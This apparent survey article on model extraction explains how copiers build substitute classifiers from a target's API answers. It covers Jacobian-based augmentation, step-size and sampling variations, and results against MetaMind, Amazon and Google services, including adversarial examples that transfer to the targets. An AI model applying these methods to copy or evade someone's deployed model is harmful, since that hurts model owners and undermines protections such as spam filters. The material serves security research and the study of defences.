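# Synthetic query generation for model stealing

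## How a model is copied through its answers

Model stealing, also called model extraction, is the copying of a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without access to its internals. A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets from example data. Because training can be expensive, companies often keep the finished model on their own servers and sell its predictions. A customer who buys enough predictions collects a large set of inputs and matching outputs, the same kind of data people use to train models.

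The *target model* is the one that someone wants to copy, and the *substitute model* is the copy (papers also say surrogate, clone or student). Each input sent to the target is a query, and the query budget is the number of queries the copier can send. Some copiers already have suitable inputs, while others have to construct them, which is called *query synthesis*. Copying a model through its answers is a form of model extraction, a recognised class of threat. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations* mentions model extraction among the threats it covers.

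### What the client sends and what comes back

An input is a list of features, which might be income, rent and age for a model that screens loan applications, or the brightness values of the pixels for an image classifier. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined five commercial and open-source services (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, BigML and PredictionIO) on which a customer could upload data, have a model trained, and then query it. All five returned a class label, such as "approve" or "refuse", and all except PredictionIO also returned confidence scores, the probabilities or similar numbers that the model attaches to its predictions. Several accepted inputs with some features left blank. Other systems also return an explanation, such as a *counterfactual explanation*, which is a nearby input that would have received a different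 prediction ("with an income of 32,000 the answer would have been yes").

These extras are very useful to a copier. A bare refusal shows which side of the *decision boundary* an applicant is on, where the boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. A refusal with a confidence of 0.51 also suggests that the boundary is close. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) assumed the harder case of *label-only access*, in which the target returns only its predicted class. They argued that real attackers get labels more often than probabilities.

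Copying is also harder when a service transforms the raw input before the model receives it, for example by turning an email into a list of word counts. A copier who doesn't know the transformation can choose the email but has only indirect control over the features the model receives.

### Why someone would want a copy

Tramèr and colleagues named three motives for stealing a model, one of which is to avoid query fees. Google's minimum price in 2016 was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and a customer who expects to need many predictions may save money by buying only enough to build a substitute, then running it for free. This hurts the model's owner and can also hurt a service that recovers its training costs through query fees.

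An attacker may also copy a model to learn about its training data, which may include medical or financial records. Many techniques for inferring such data work better when the attacker has the model's parameters, so copying the model can be a first step. Some kinds of model store training examples directly in their parameters.

The last motive is evasion. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter can test messages on the copy until one gets through. More generally, the copier can use the substitute to make *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them, then try them on the target. *Transferability* is the rate at which adversarial examples made on the substitute also fool the target. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) groups the motives into theft, where the copier wants the model for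 its own sake, and reconnaissance, where the copy serves a later attack. These two motives call for different qualities in a copy.

### Accuracy, fidelity and equivalence

*Accuracy* is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which substitute and target agree, whether or not the target is right. If a spam filter classifies 90 of 100 test emails correctly, a substitute that gives the same answer on all 100 has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A second substitute that classifies all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity, because it disagrees with the target on the ten emails that the target gets wrong. A thief would presumably prefer the second substitute, but a spammer would prefer the first, because the spammer is looking for the target's mistakes.

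The highest-fidelity copy is the *functionally equivalent copy*, which gives the target's output on every possible input. Even this is weaker than recovering the target's parameters. A neural network consists of layers of simple units (neurons), each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. In the common ReLU design, the neuron outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and its constant while halving its outgoing weights changes the parameters but not the network's output on any input, so a copier cannot distinguish the two versions by querying them. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their weights, also leaves the output unchanged. As Jagielski and colleagues point out, a copier with only inputs and outputs can at best find one of the networks that behave identically to the target.

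The same paper also proves that deciding whether two neural networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of weights available, so no known efficient method works in every case. Researchers therefore mostly estimate agreement on a sample of inputs, and the estimate depends on which inputs they choose.

### Two ways to measure agreement

Tramèr and colleagues measured how often the target and substitute disagree on two samples of inputs. *Test error* is the fraction of held-out real inputs on which the two models disagree. *Uniform error* is the same fraction for inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, and Tramèr and colleagues found 10,000 draws enough for a stable estimate. Fidelity is one minus the error, so test error gives fidelity on realistic inputs and uniform error gives fidelity over the entire input space.

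A copy can have a low test error and a high uniform error. Suppose a loan model has two features, income and rent, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and rent rises in step with income among real applicants. The target approves anyone whose income exceeds 0.5, while the substitute approves anyone whose rent exceeds 0.5. On real applicants the two agree almost every time, because high earners pay high rents, so the test error is close to zero. On uniformly drawn inputs, income and rent are unrelated, so half of all draws have one feature above 0.5 and the other below it, and the uniform error is 50%.

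Test error can also be higher than uniform error. If all real applicants have values below 0.1 on both features, they occupy a corner that makes up 1% of the space. A substitute that is wrong throughout that corner and right everywhere else has a uniform error of 1% and a test error of 100%.

In practice, the gap between a substitute's accuracy in matching the target on test inputs and on inputs drawn uniformly at random tends to be smaller. In one experiment by Tramèr and colleagues on a small neural network, a substitute built from 1,112 queries matched the target on 98.17% of test inputs and 94.32% of uniformly random ones. With ten times as many queries, both figures exceeded 99.9%.

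Both measures count only whether the labels match. When the target returns confidence scores, a stricter comparison is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of scores. If the target gives 0.7 and 0.3 to two classes and the substitute gives 0.6 and 0.4, the labels agree but the distance is 0.1.

### Why the copier cannot ask about everything

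Papernot and colleagues explain that a copier can't in practice query every possible input and keep the answers in a table, because M features that can each take K values give K^M inputs. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million inputs, which would have cost about $500 to query at Google's minimum price in 2016. Thirty give about a billion, at more than $500,000. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, has roughly 10^1888 possible versions. The volume of queries would also have made the copier easy to detect long before the money ran out.

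In the worst case, copying a model takes a huge number of queries, however cleverly they are chosen. Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer networks that return a non-zero value on only a tiny part of the input space, so a copier has to hit that part by chance to learn anything about it. For a network twelve neurons wide with 256 possible values per feature, this takes on the order of 256^4, or four billion, queries. A practical method has to assume that the target is not built like this, and most trained models presumably aren't.

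So the copier must choose a small number of inputs, and they can come from three places.

Collected data is the most obvious source of queries. The copier needs no labels, since the target supplies them, and Jagielski and colleagues argue that a copier will usually have suitable inputs anyway, because there is little reason to steal a classifier without data to classify. They used part of a public collection of 1.3 million images to attack a model trained on a billion private ones. Collecting data works for everyday photographs but is less realistic for medical scans or bank transactions, where the data may be private or scarce. A copier engaged in reconnaissance may have no collection at all.

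Random noise is easy to generate and requires no knowledge of the task. It can be enough to copy simple models that return confidence scores. But when Papernot and colleagues tried to train substitutes for a deep neural network on Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve), the substitutes failed to learn. They suggest that the noise was too unlike the inputs the target was made for. An image of static does not resemble any digit, so the target's label for it may reveal little about where the target draws the boundary between 3s and 8s.

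The remaining option is to construct the inputs. Many methods derive queries from a *seed set*, a few realistic inputs such as a handful of images per digit, while others use no seed inputs. Adaptive methods use each reply to help choose the next query, whereas non-adaptive methods fix all their queries in advance and can send them in a single batch.

### Membership queries, and who answers them

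The idea of learning from constructed questions is older than commercial prediction services. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied how a learner can identify an unknown set by questioning a source of correct answers, called an oracle. In a *membership query*, the learner presents one item and is told whether it belongs to the set. In her poker example, the set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second, so the learner presents a specific pair to find out whether the first hand wins. A client who sends an input to a two-class model under label-only access is making a membership query.

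Angluin also foresaw that realistic queries could be hard to construct. For example, if the oracle is a doctor who judges X-rays for tumours, the learner would have to produce convincing simulated X-rays. Eric Baum and Kevin Lang met a similar problem in 1992, when they asked people to label handwritten characters that a learning algorithm had constructed. According to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), many of the images were artificial hybrids with no recognisable symbol. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as a blur midway between a "5" and a "7", which people labelled very inconsistently.

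Constructed queries that are hard for people to label can still work well for copying a model, because a neural network returns some output for any input of the right format. If the network is deterministic, it returns the same output each time. Baum and Lang had used a network as the source of answers in an earlier experiment. A blurred image between a "5" and a "7" is a rather good query, because it lies near the decision boundary, where the copier most needs to know what the target does. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) accordingly treats model copying as a form of learning by query synthesis.

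People had also copied models this way for benign reasons. Settles describes TREPAN, a 1996 algorithm that queried a neural network to build a decision tree humans could read, and work from 2006 that compressed large, slow models into small ones. In both cases, the learner could construct new inputs and get the answers from another model.

Constructed queries are not guaranteed to save effort. Freund, Seung and colleagues observed that the positive results in the field were each specific to one class of functions. They also cited a proof that membership queries cannot reduce the number of examples needed for "probably approximately correct" learning. This standard requires the learner to reach a low error, with high probability, on whatever distribution the natural inputs follow. A learner who invents every input never finds out which inputs are common, and mistakes on common inputs count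 most under this standard. In the loan example, a copy could be accurate over the whole input space but inaccurate on real applicants. The lack of a general guarantee also helps explain why the methods for copying models differ so much from one model family to another.

### Gradients, Jacobians and trees

Much of that difference depends on whether a model's output changes smoothly with its input. It does in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The decision boundary is a straight line when there are two features and a flat surface, or hyperplane, when there are more. Logistic regression is a linear model that also converts the total into a confidence score between 0 and 1. Neural networks have curved or many-sided boundaries, but their confidence scores usually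 change smoothly too.

For such models, the *gradient* of a score lists the rate at which the score changes with each feature. Suppose that at some input the "approve" score rises by 0.3 per unit of income and falls by 0.2 per unit of rent. Its gradient is (0.3, −0.2), and raising income by 0.1 would raise the score by about 0.03. The *Jacobian* is a matrix with the gradient of each class's score as a row. Here the "refuse" row would be (−0.3, 0.2), since the two scores always add up to 1. Each row shows which way to move an input to make that class more or less likely. A copier can compute the substitute's Jacobian directly, but not the target's, because the copier has no access to the target's internals.

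Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the parameters instead of the input. The trainer measures the mismatch between the model's outputs and the desired ones, called the loss, computes how the loss changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. To train a substitute, the copier uses the target's answers as the desired outputs.

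A decision tree, by contrast, is a sequence of questions about single features, such as whether income is above 0.5 and, if so, whether rent is below 0.3. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, an endpoint that holds a label and often a confidence score. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same output, so a small change to an input can change the output only if it crosses a threshold. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show where the thresholds lie. The copier can find one by *line search*, starting with two inputs that get different outputs. The copier queries the point halfway between them, keeps a half whose endpoints still get different outputs, and repeats. Ten rounds shrink the interval to about a thousandth of its original length.

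## Expanding a seed set along the substitute's gradient

Line search finds one point on the decision boundary at a time, which suits a model with a modest number of sharp thresholds. An image classifier has a boundary in hundreds of dimensions, and the copier can't compute the target's gradients there, so Papernot and colleagues used the substitute's gradients instead. The copier trains a rough substitute on a few labelled inputs, works out which small changes to each input would move the substitute's score, and sends the changed inputs to the target as new queries. The technique is called *Jacobian-based dataset augmentation*, which later papers often shorten to JBDA.

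Papernot and colleagues wanted adversarial examples that would fool the target. They needed a substitute whose decision boundary resembled the target's closely enough for those examples to transfer, and they wanted to train it with few queries. They state that they did not design the augmentation to maximise the substitute's accuracy, so a substitute that misclassified a fifth of its test images could still count as a success.

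### One round of augmentation

The copier begins by collecting a seed set, for instance ten images of each digit from 0 to 9, and choosing a type of model for the substitute. The choice takes only general knowledge of the task. For pictures, the usual option is a convolutional network, a neural network whose early layers look for small local patterns. The copier then repeats four steps:

1. Send every new input to the target and record the label.
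2. Train the substitute from scratch on all the inputs labelled so far.
3. For each input, compute the row of the substitute's Jacobian that belongs to the label the target gave. Keep only the signs of its entries, multiply them by a step size λ, and add the result to the input.
4. Add the resulting inputs to the set, keeping the old ones, and return to step 1.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

new set = old set ∪ { x + λ·sgn(J_F(x)[label of x]) : x in old set }

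where F is the substitute, J_F(x) is its Jacobian at the input x, and sgn turns each positive entry into +1 and each negative entry into −1. Papernot and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.1 on pixels that run from 0 to 1. Because only the signs survive, a pixel that barely affects the score moves as far as one that dominates it, and up to 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 digit shift at once.

The copier follows these directions because the substitute's output changes along them, so more labels are needed there to learn how the target's output changes. Finding the directions requires no queries. The first substitutes are poor, and their directions presumably are too, but each round adds labels from the target and produces a better substitute for the next round.

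### Which way the step goes

For example, suppose the inputs have two features, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the current substitute predicts the positive class when the score 2x1 − x2 is above zero. The target has labelled the seed (0.6, 0.4) positive, and the substitute gives it a score of 0.8. The score rises by 2 per unit of x1 and falls by 1 per unit of x2, so the Jacobian row is (2, −1) and its signs are (+1, −1). With λ = 0.1, the new query is (0.7, 0.3), and its score is 1.1.

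The boundary is where the score equals zero, so this step moved away from it. With λ = −0.1, the new query would be (0.5, 0.5), which has a score of 0.5 and is closer to the boundary.

This is odd for a method meant to learn a boundary. A query deeper inside the positive region will often get the label "positive" again, which teaches the copier something only if the substitute is badly wrong there. Later papers tend to describe the opposite step under the same name. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) writes the rule with the gradient of the substitute's loss instead of its score. The loss goes up when the score of the labelled class goes down, so adding the gradient now moves the sample towards the boundary. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) likewise describes Jacobian augmentation as pushing samples towards class boundaries,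 in the direction that most increases the loss. Results reported for "JBDA" may therefore come from different rules.

The sign also matters in the original work, because a second paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), refined the method by reversing the step every τ rounds. It replaced λ in round ρ with λ·(−1)^⌊ρ/τ⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 3 and rounds numbered from zero, rounds 0 to 2 step forwards, rounds 3 to 5 step backwards, and so on.

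Suppose the substitute in the example never changes and the target keeps answering "positive". Three forward rounds produce queries with scores of 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7. The seed stays in the set, so the next three rounds also step backwards from it, producing queries with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. The last one, at (0.3, 0.7), is across the substitute's boundary. If the target labels that point "positive" too, the copier has found a mistake in the substitute, which the next training run can correct.

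When one neural network copied another trained on handwritten digits, switching from a constant step to an alternating one raised their agreement on test images from 78.01% to 89.28%. Papernot and colleagues explained this differently from what the example suggests. They noted that after a few rounds in one direction, the synthetic inputs leave the permitted range, and the copier has to clip them to the nearest valid values. In the example, the fourth forward step reaches (1.0, 0.0). The fifth would reach (1.1, −0.1), which the copier clips to (1.0, 0.0), so the fifth query repeats the fourth and the copier learns nothing from it. Reversing the step brings later queries back inside the range.

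Both explanations could be right, and the agreement figures don't distinguish between them. Comparing constant positive and constant negative steps on inputs far from the edges of the range would help. Papernot and colleagues tried shrinking the step over time, but this brought no substantial improvement.

### Keeping the number of queries down

Each round doubles the set, so n seeds become n·2^ρ inputs after ρ rounds. The copier needs to send each input only once, so this is also the total number of queries. A hundred seeds require 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. The last figure is about twice the number of images that Papernot and colleagues used to train their targets.

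Many of these queries can be nearly redundant. If the signs in the Jacobian row never changed, six forward rounds would turn one seed into 64 entries but at most seven different inputs, all on a single line. The real set is more varied because retraining changes the signs and different images start with different signs. But every query is still a modified seed, and with λ = 0.1, no pixel can move more than 0.6 from its starting value in six rounds.

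To stop the doubling, the second paper introduced *reservoir sampling*. The copier augments the whole set for the first σ rounds, then picks only κ inputs at random to augment in each later round. The total falls from n·2^ρ to

n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ).

With 100 seeds, σ = 3, κ = 400 and ten rounds, this gives 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

Reservoir sampling draws κ random items from a list in one pass. It fills a reservoir with the first κ items, then each later item may replace a random one in the reservoir, with a probability that shrinks as the pass goes on. Every item ends up with the same chance of selection. The method is most useful for lists of unknown length, but a copier knows how many inputs are in the set, so an ordinary random draw would work as well.

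At Google's 2016 minimum price, sampling would have saved about $50 in this example. Quotas and detection were stronger reasons for sampling, and Papernot and colleagues cite both. Sampling reduced fidelity moderately. In the test with two neural networks, agreement fell from 89.28% to 82.90%, still above the 78.01% of the original method with neither refinement.

### Handwritten digits and traffic signs

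The first target outside the laboratory was a classifier hosted by MetaMind, a start-up that trained neural networks for customers online. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and after 36 hours the service returned a model with a measured accuracy of 94.97%. They could not see the model's architecture or parameters, and it output only labels. This model and the Amazon and Google models they tested later were all on their own accounts, and they told all three companies about the attacks.

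They used two seed sets. One was 150 images from MNIST's test set, which the target had not trained on but which came from the same collection as its training data. The other was 100 digits they drew with a laptop trackpad, to check that the attack didn't depend on having images similar to the training data.

Before any augmentation, the substitute seeded with the MNIST images classified 24.86% of unused test images correctly, and the one seeded with the trackpad digits classified 18.70% correctly. After six rounds, they reached 81.20% and 67.00%. The last two rounds quadrupled the MNIST substitute's queries, from 2,400 to 9,600 by the doubling formula, but raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point, from 80.36%. The trackpad substitute was still improving quickly, from 40.64% to 67.00% over the same two rounds.

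The next stage was to make adversarial examples with the *fast gradient sign method*, which computes the gradient of the substitute's loss at an image and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This closely resembles an augmentation step with the sign reversed, but the steps are larger. With ε = 0.3, each pixel can move by up to 30% of its range, which Papernot and colleagues considered small enough for people still to recognise the digit. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the examples made on the MNIST substitute and 78.72% of those made on the trackpad substitute. These transfer rates differ by less than 6 points, although the substitutes' accuracies differed by 14.

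These rates include images that the target would have got wrong anyway, but at about 95% accuracy those account for only a few points. The choice of ε matters much more. In a calibration test on a network that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, transferability was 22.35% at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. Raising the augmentation step size λ from 0.1 to 0.3 changed the substitute's accuracy by no more than 3% but cut transferability at ε = 0.25 to 10.82%, a drop that someone tuning λ on accuracy alone would miss.

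For a harder task, Papernot and colleagues trained a target on 35,000 small colour photographs from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 types of sign. Two substitutes started from 1,000 seeds and reached 71.42% accuracy, while a third started from 500 and reached 60.12%. At ε = 0.3, transferability ranged from 64.24% to 69.03%, and the least accurate substitute did as well as the others or better. They concluded that accuracy and transferability are not strongly correlated.

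Their comparison of nine substitute architectures on digits suggests the opposite. The most accurate substitute (82.81%) also had the highest transferability (75.74%), and the three least accurate had the lowest, between 43.48% and 54.45%. Architecture could explain both patterns, since the best substitute had the same architecture as the target and the three worst had no convolutional layers. Papernot and colleagues describe the influence of architecture as limited. That seems to understate a spread in transferability of more than 30 points, though the differences narrowed with larger perturbations.

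Papernot and colleagues also looked at why adversarial examples transfer between models. Under the fast gradient sign method, two models produce identical perturbations if their loss gradients have the same signs at every pixel. Using a target whose gradients they could inspect, they compared its signs with the substitute's across 10,000 test images. The two matched more often than chance in the centre of the image, where the digit is, and the match improved as augmentation went on. This would explain how a substitute that mislabels many images can still produce effective adversarial examples, since it needs roughly the right signs on the pixels that matter.

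### The Amazon and Google tests

MetaMind had advertised that it used neural networks, but the researchers did not initially know how the targets in the second paper, Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Prediction API, trained their models. Both services produced classifiers with about 92% accuracy from the MNIST digits. The researchers discarded Amazon's confidence scores so that the attack used only labels.

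Starting from 100 seeds, they trained two substitutes for each target, a neural network and a logistic regression. Logistic regression works because the method requires only that the *substitute* have a Jacobian. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples at ε = 0.3 that each target misclassified.

| Queries | Method | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
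|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 3 rounds, constant step | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 6,400 | 6 rounds, constant step | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |
| 2,000 | 6 rounds, alternating step and reservoir sampling | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |

The logistic substitute needed only 800 queries to fool Amazon's model 96.19% of the time. The researchers later learned from Amazon's documentation that the service trained a form of logistic regression, which explained the result. In a separate experiment, they trained several logistic models on different parts of MNIST and found that adversarial examples made for one model fooled another more than 94% of the time. They never learned what kind of model Google used. Together, the two refinements cut the queries by more than two thirds compared with six ordinary rounds and lowered the success rate on Amazon by about one percentage point.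 On Google, the rate fell by more than five points with the network substitute but rose by more than five with the logistic one, so the refinements' effect on success is hard to predict.

Making the target more robust gave mixed results. Papernot and colleagues added adversarial examples to the Google model's training data, then attacked it again with a new substitute. The substitute's examples fooled the model 94.2% of the time after three rounds and 100% after six. A neural network that they trained on fresh adversarial examples at every step did better, provided the perturbation size, ε, was large enough in training. When trained with ε = 0.15, it still misclassified up to 71.25% of the substitute's examples. When trained with ε = 0.3, it misclassified 1.31% of them at ε = 0.3 and 10.30% at ε = 0.4.

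They also tested defensive distillation, a training method that flattens a model's gradients near its training data. It stopped adversarial examples computed from the target's own gradients, but those made on a substitute still worked because the substitute was trained without distillation and had ordinary gradients. All of these measures address what someone does with a copy. An owner can also try to detect the queries used to make the copy, although Papernot and colleagues expected that copiers could avoid detection by spreading the queries over several accounts.

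A new customer could not repeat these tests on any of the three original services. Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Salesforce Acquires A.I. Startup MetaMind* that MetaMind's service would close on 4 May 2016 for free users and on 4 June for monthly subscribers. Google shut down its Prediction API on 30 April 2018. Amazon's service no longer accepts new users or receives updates, according to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*, which directs readers to a newer product, SageMaker AI.

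### Agreement across five kinds of target

Fooling a target shows only indirectly how well the substitute copies it, so the second paper also measured agreement between substitute and target for five kinds of target trained on MNIST. These were a neural network, a logistic regression, a decision tree, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a nearest-neighbour classifier. A linear SVM places each boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training images and gives each new image the label of the closest one.

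The table shows the percentage of test images on which each substitute matched its target after nine rounds from 100 seeds.

| Substitute and method | Neural network | Logistic regression | SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, constant step | 78.01 | 82.17 | 79.68 | 62.75 | 81.83 |
| Network, alternating step | 89.28 | 89.16 | 83.79 | 61.10 | 85.67 |
| Network, alternating step and reservoir sampling | 82.90 | 83.33 | 77.22 | 48.62 | 82.46 |
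| Logistic, constant step | 64.93 | 72.00 | 71.56 | 38.44 | 70.74 |
| Logistic, alternating step | 69.20 | 84.01 | 82.19 | 34.14 | 71.02 |
| Logistic, alternating step and reservoir sampling | 67.85 | 78.94 | 79.20 | 41.93 | 70.92 |

Network substitutes with an alternating step matched every target except the tree on more than 83% of images. Logistic substitutes came close to that rate only for the logistic and SVM targets, whose boundaries are also flat. With reservoir sampling, logistic substitutes matched the SVM slightly better than the network did. They also take little compute to train and stop improving sooner, so a copier who needs only a rough substitute may prefer a logistic one.

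SVMs made very poor substitutes for anything but other SVMs. For SVM substitutes, Papernot and colleagues changed the rule to step at right angles to the SVM's boundary, with a minus sign that they said was meant to find points near it. The SVM substitute matched 79.80% of the SVM target's labels but only about 12% of the neural network's and the logistic model's, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Neither refinement helped. They thought the way SVMs learn their boundaries might be responsible, but left the question open.

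The decision tree had the worst match in every row of the table. The paper suggested that this could be because a tree is not differentiable, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the augmentation rule uses the substitute's derivatives, not the target's. With label-only access, the output of every other target also changes only at a decision boundary. The nearest-neighbour target has no useful gradient either, yet network substitutes matched it on 82% to 86% of images.

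The shape of the tree's regions seems a likelier cause. Each node in the tree tests a single pixel, so changing a few pixels can send an image to a different leaf. The paper's adversarial examples give some evidence of this. Those for the tree altered the image by an average of 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for those made on the network, the logistic model and the SVM. An augmentation step shifts most of the pixels and may cross several of the tree's thresholds at once. The label returned could then have little to do with the digit, and two similar queries could get unrelated labels. A substitute with a smooth boundary would have trouble fitting these labels, especially when there are few of them. This is consistent with the fall in the network substitute's agreement with the tree, from 61.10% to 48.62%, when reservoir sampling reduced the number of queries.

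The tree's own mistakes may also have contributed. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) found that substitutes reproduce a target's correct answers much more reliably than its wrong ones. In one experiment, on a network with 93.61% accuracy, the substitute matched 98.44% of the correct answers and 21.13% of the wrong ones. A single tree working on raw pixels usually makes more mistakes than the other four kinds of model. But if the tree were wrong on 15% of images, failing to copy any of those mistakes would lower agreement by only 15 points, and the tree trails the next-worst target by between 15 and 35. Searching for a tree's thresholds directly can produce a much more faithful copy.

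The tree was easy to fool with adversarial examples made on other models, even though its substitutes agreed with it poorly. In another experiment, the researchers trained one model of each kind on the full MNIST training set, made adversarial examples on each, and tested them on the others. The tree was the most vulnerable, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, depending on which model they were made on. The neural network was the least vulnerable, at 0.82% to 38.27%. The source models were trained on 50,000 images rather than starting from 100 seeds, so the rates for query-trained substitutes could be lower.

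### More complex images

JBDA did much worse on images that are harder to classify than handwritten digits. Kariyappa and colleagues, whose own method generates queries without seeds, ran JBDA as a comparison on four image classifiers, using 100 seeds, six rounds and λ = 0.1, and measured the substitutes' accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, the substitute reached 62.65%, or 0.69 times the target's accuracy. The ratio was 0.27 on CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object, 0.18 on photographs of house numbers, and 0.13 on the traffic signs. Queries of pure random noise produced a far better substitute on the house numbers, with 77.68% accuracy against JBDA's 17.16%.

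They attributed part of the problem to queries that stay too close to the seeds. They also found that accuracy stopped improving after six rounds. This is consistent with how the method works, since augmentation produces more variations of each seed without adding a new object, angle or background.

The comparison nevertheless put JBDA at a disadvantage. It reached 12.80% with 100 seeds for 43 types of traffic sign, fewer than three per type, whereas Papernot and colleagues had reached 71.42% on the same benchmark with 1,000 seeds. Six rounds from 100 seeds also means about 6,400 queries, while Kariyappa and colleagues allowed their own method up to 30 million. They used the version of the rule that follows the loss, and they did not measure the transferability of adversarial examples, which was the original method's purpose. Their results still show that a small seed set is not enough for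 this method to produce an accurate copy of a complex image classifier.

Researchers still use JBDA, often for purposes its inventors did not have in mind. It belongs to a wider family of methods called adversarial augmentation. In their review of 44 papers on copying image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues call this family the most common way to improve the quality of a copier's data. They describe its aim as correcting the substitute near its decision boundary. Later methods in the family change how the copier perturbs each input. JBDA has also become a standard test for defences. *DeepTracer* (2025) proposes a watermark for recognising stolen models and includes JBDA among the attacks that the watermark must survive. It treats label-only access as an extension of JBDA, although the original 2016 method already used only labels.

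## Other ways to perturb a seed set

A copier who expands a seed set must choose the direction and length of each step, whether to split it into smaller steps, and how to train the substitute between rounds. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) tried alternatives for each choice on handwritten digits and traffic signs. Other researchers replaced the gradient step with random noise, started from a pretrained network, or tried to reconstruct the target's training images.

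### Steps towards a random class

Juuti and colleagues took as their baseline the version of Jacobian augmentation that raises the substitute's loss:

x′ = x + λ·sgn(∇L(x, c))

Here c is the label the target gave to x, L(x, c) is the substitute's loss for that label, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The step is *untargeted* because it makes c less likely without aiming at any other class.

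Untargeted steps can lead back to inputs the copier has already queried. Suppose again that the substitute predicts the positive class when 2x1 − x2 is above zero. The input (0.3, 0.5) scores 0.1, so it is positive. A step with λ = 0.1 moves it to (0.2, 0.6), which scores −0.2. If the target labels the new point negative, the next step raises the loss for "negative" and returns to (0.3, 0.5). Juuti and colleagues saw a similar effect in a toy problem with two features and three classes. When training changed the substitute too little between rounds, untargeted steps produced no new points after the first.

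A *targeted* step picks another class, t, and lowers the loss for it:

x′ = x − λ·sgn(∇L(x, t))

In the random-target version, the copier draws t at random, so one image of a 3 can be shifted towards an 8 and another towards a 1. Juuti and colleagues made three such queries from each input per round, which quadruples the set instead of doubling it. A hundred seeds then grow to 102,400 inputs in five rounds rather than ten.

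Either kind of step can also be *iterated*: the copier divides λ into k smaller steps of λ/k and recomputes the gradient before each one. With λ = 0.1 and five small steps, a pixel whose gradient changes sign once, after the third step, ends up 0.02 from its starting value, while a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign moves the full 0.1. Pixels can move by different amounts, which a single signed step doesn't allow.

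The last alternative, the colour shift, doesn't use a substitute model. It adds one random amount to the red value of every pixel, another to the green and another to the blue. It makes grey images uniformly lighter or darker by λ.

### How the substitute is trained

The original method trained the substitute for only ten passes over the data in each round, at a fixed learning rate (the size of each parameter update). Juuti and colleagues chose the number of passes and the learning rate by cross-validation on the seeds. They split the labelled seeds into five parts, trained on four, measured accuracy on the fifth, and rotated the parts. They tried 30 combinations and used the best one for the rest of the attack. They also used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting.

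With ten seeds per class, this raised agreement with the target from 40.0% to 82.9% on digits and from 4.8% to 32.0% on traffic signs, before the copier had constructed any queries. It also lengthened a full attack on digits from four and a half minutes to 26.

The table shows results after about 100,000 queries. *Agreement* is measured on unused real images and gives every class of sign equal weight, however rare. *Transfer* is the percentage of adversarial examples that made the target output the wrong class the copier had chosen. The step size λ is 25.5/255, a tenth of the pixel range, unless the table gives another value.

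| Training and step | Digits, agreement | Digits, transfer | Signs, agreement | Signs, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training, untargeted single step | 95.1 | 10.6 | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| Cross-validated, untargeted single step | 96.0 | 28.3 | 39.6 | 59.3 |
| Cross-validated, untargeted iterated step | 95.9 | 27.7 | 45.2 | 51.8 |
| Cross-validated, random-target single step | 96.8 | 32.9 | 26.1 | 59.5 |
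| Cross-validated, random-target iterated step | 96.7 | 32.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| Same, with λ = 64/255 | 97.9 | 39.3 | 47.6 | 84.8 |
| Cross-validated, colour shift | 88.9 | 6.4 | 63.9 | 9.5 |

The first two rows appear to differ only in training, and that change raised transfer on digits by almost 18 points. The later changes to the step together added another 11. On signs, the change in training alone more than doubled agreement, so much of the original method's weakness there may have come from an undertrained substitute.

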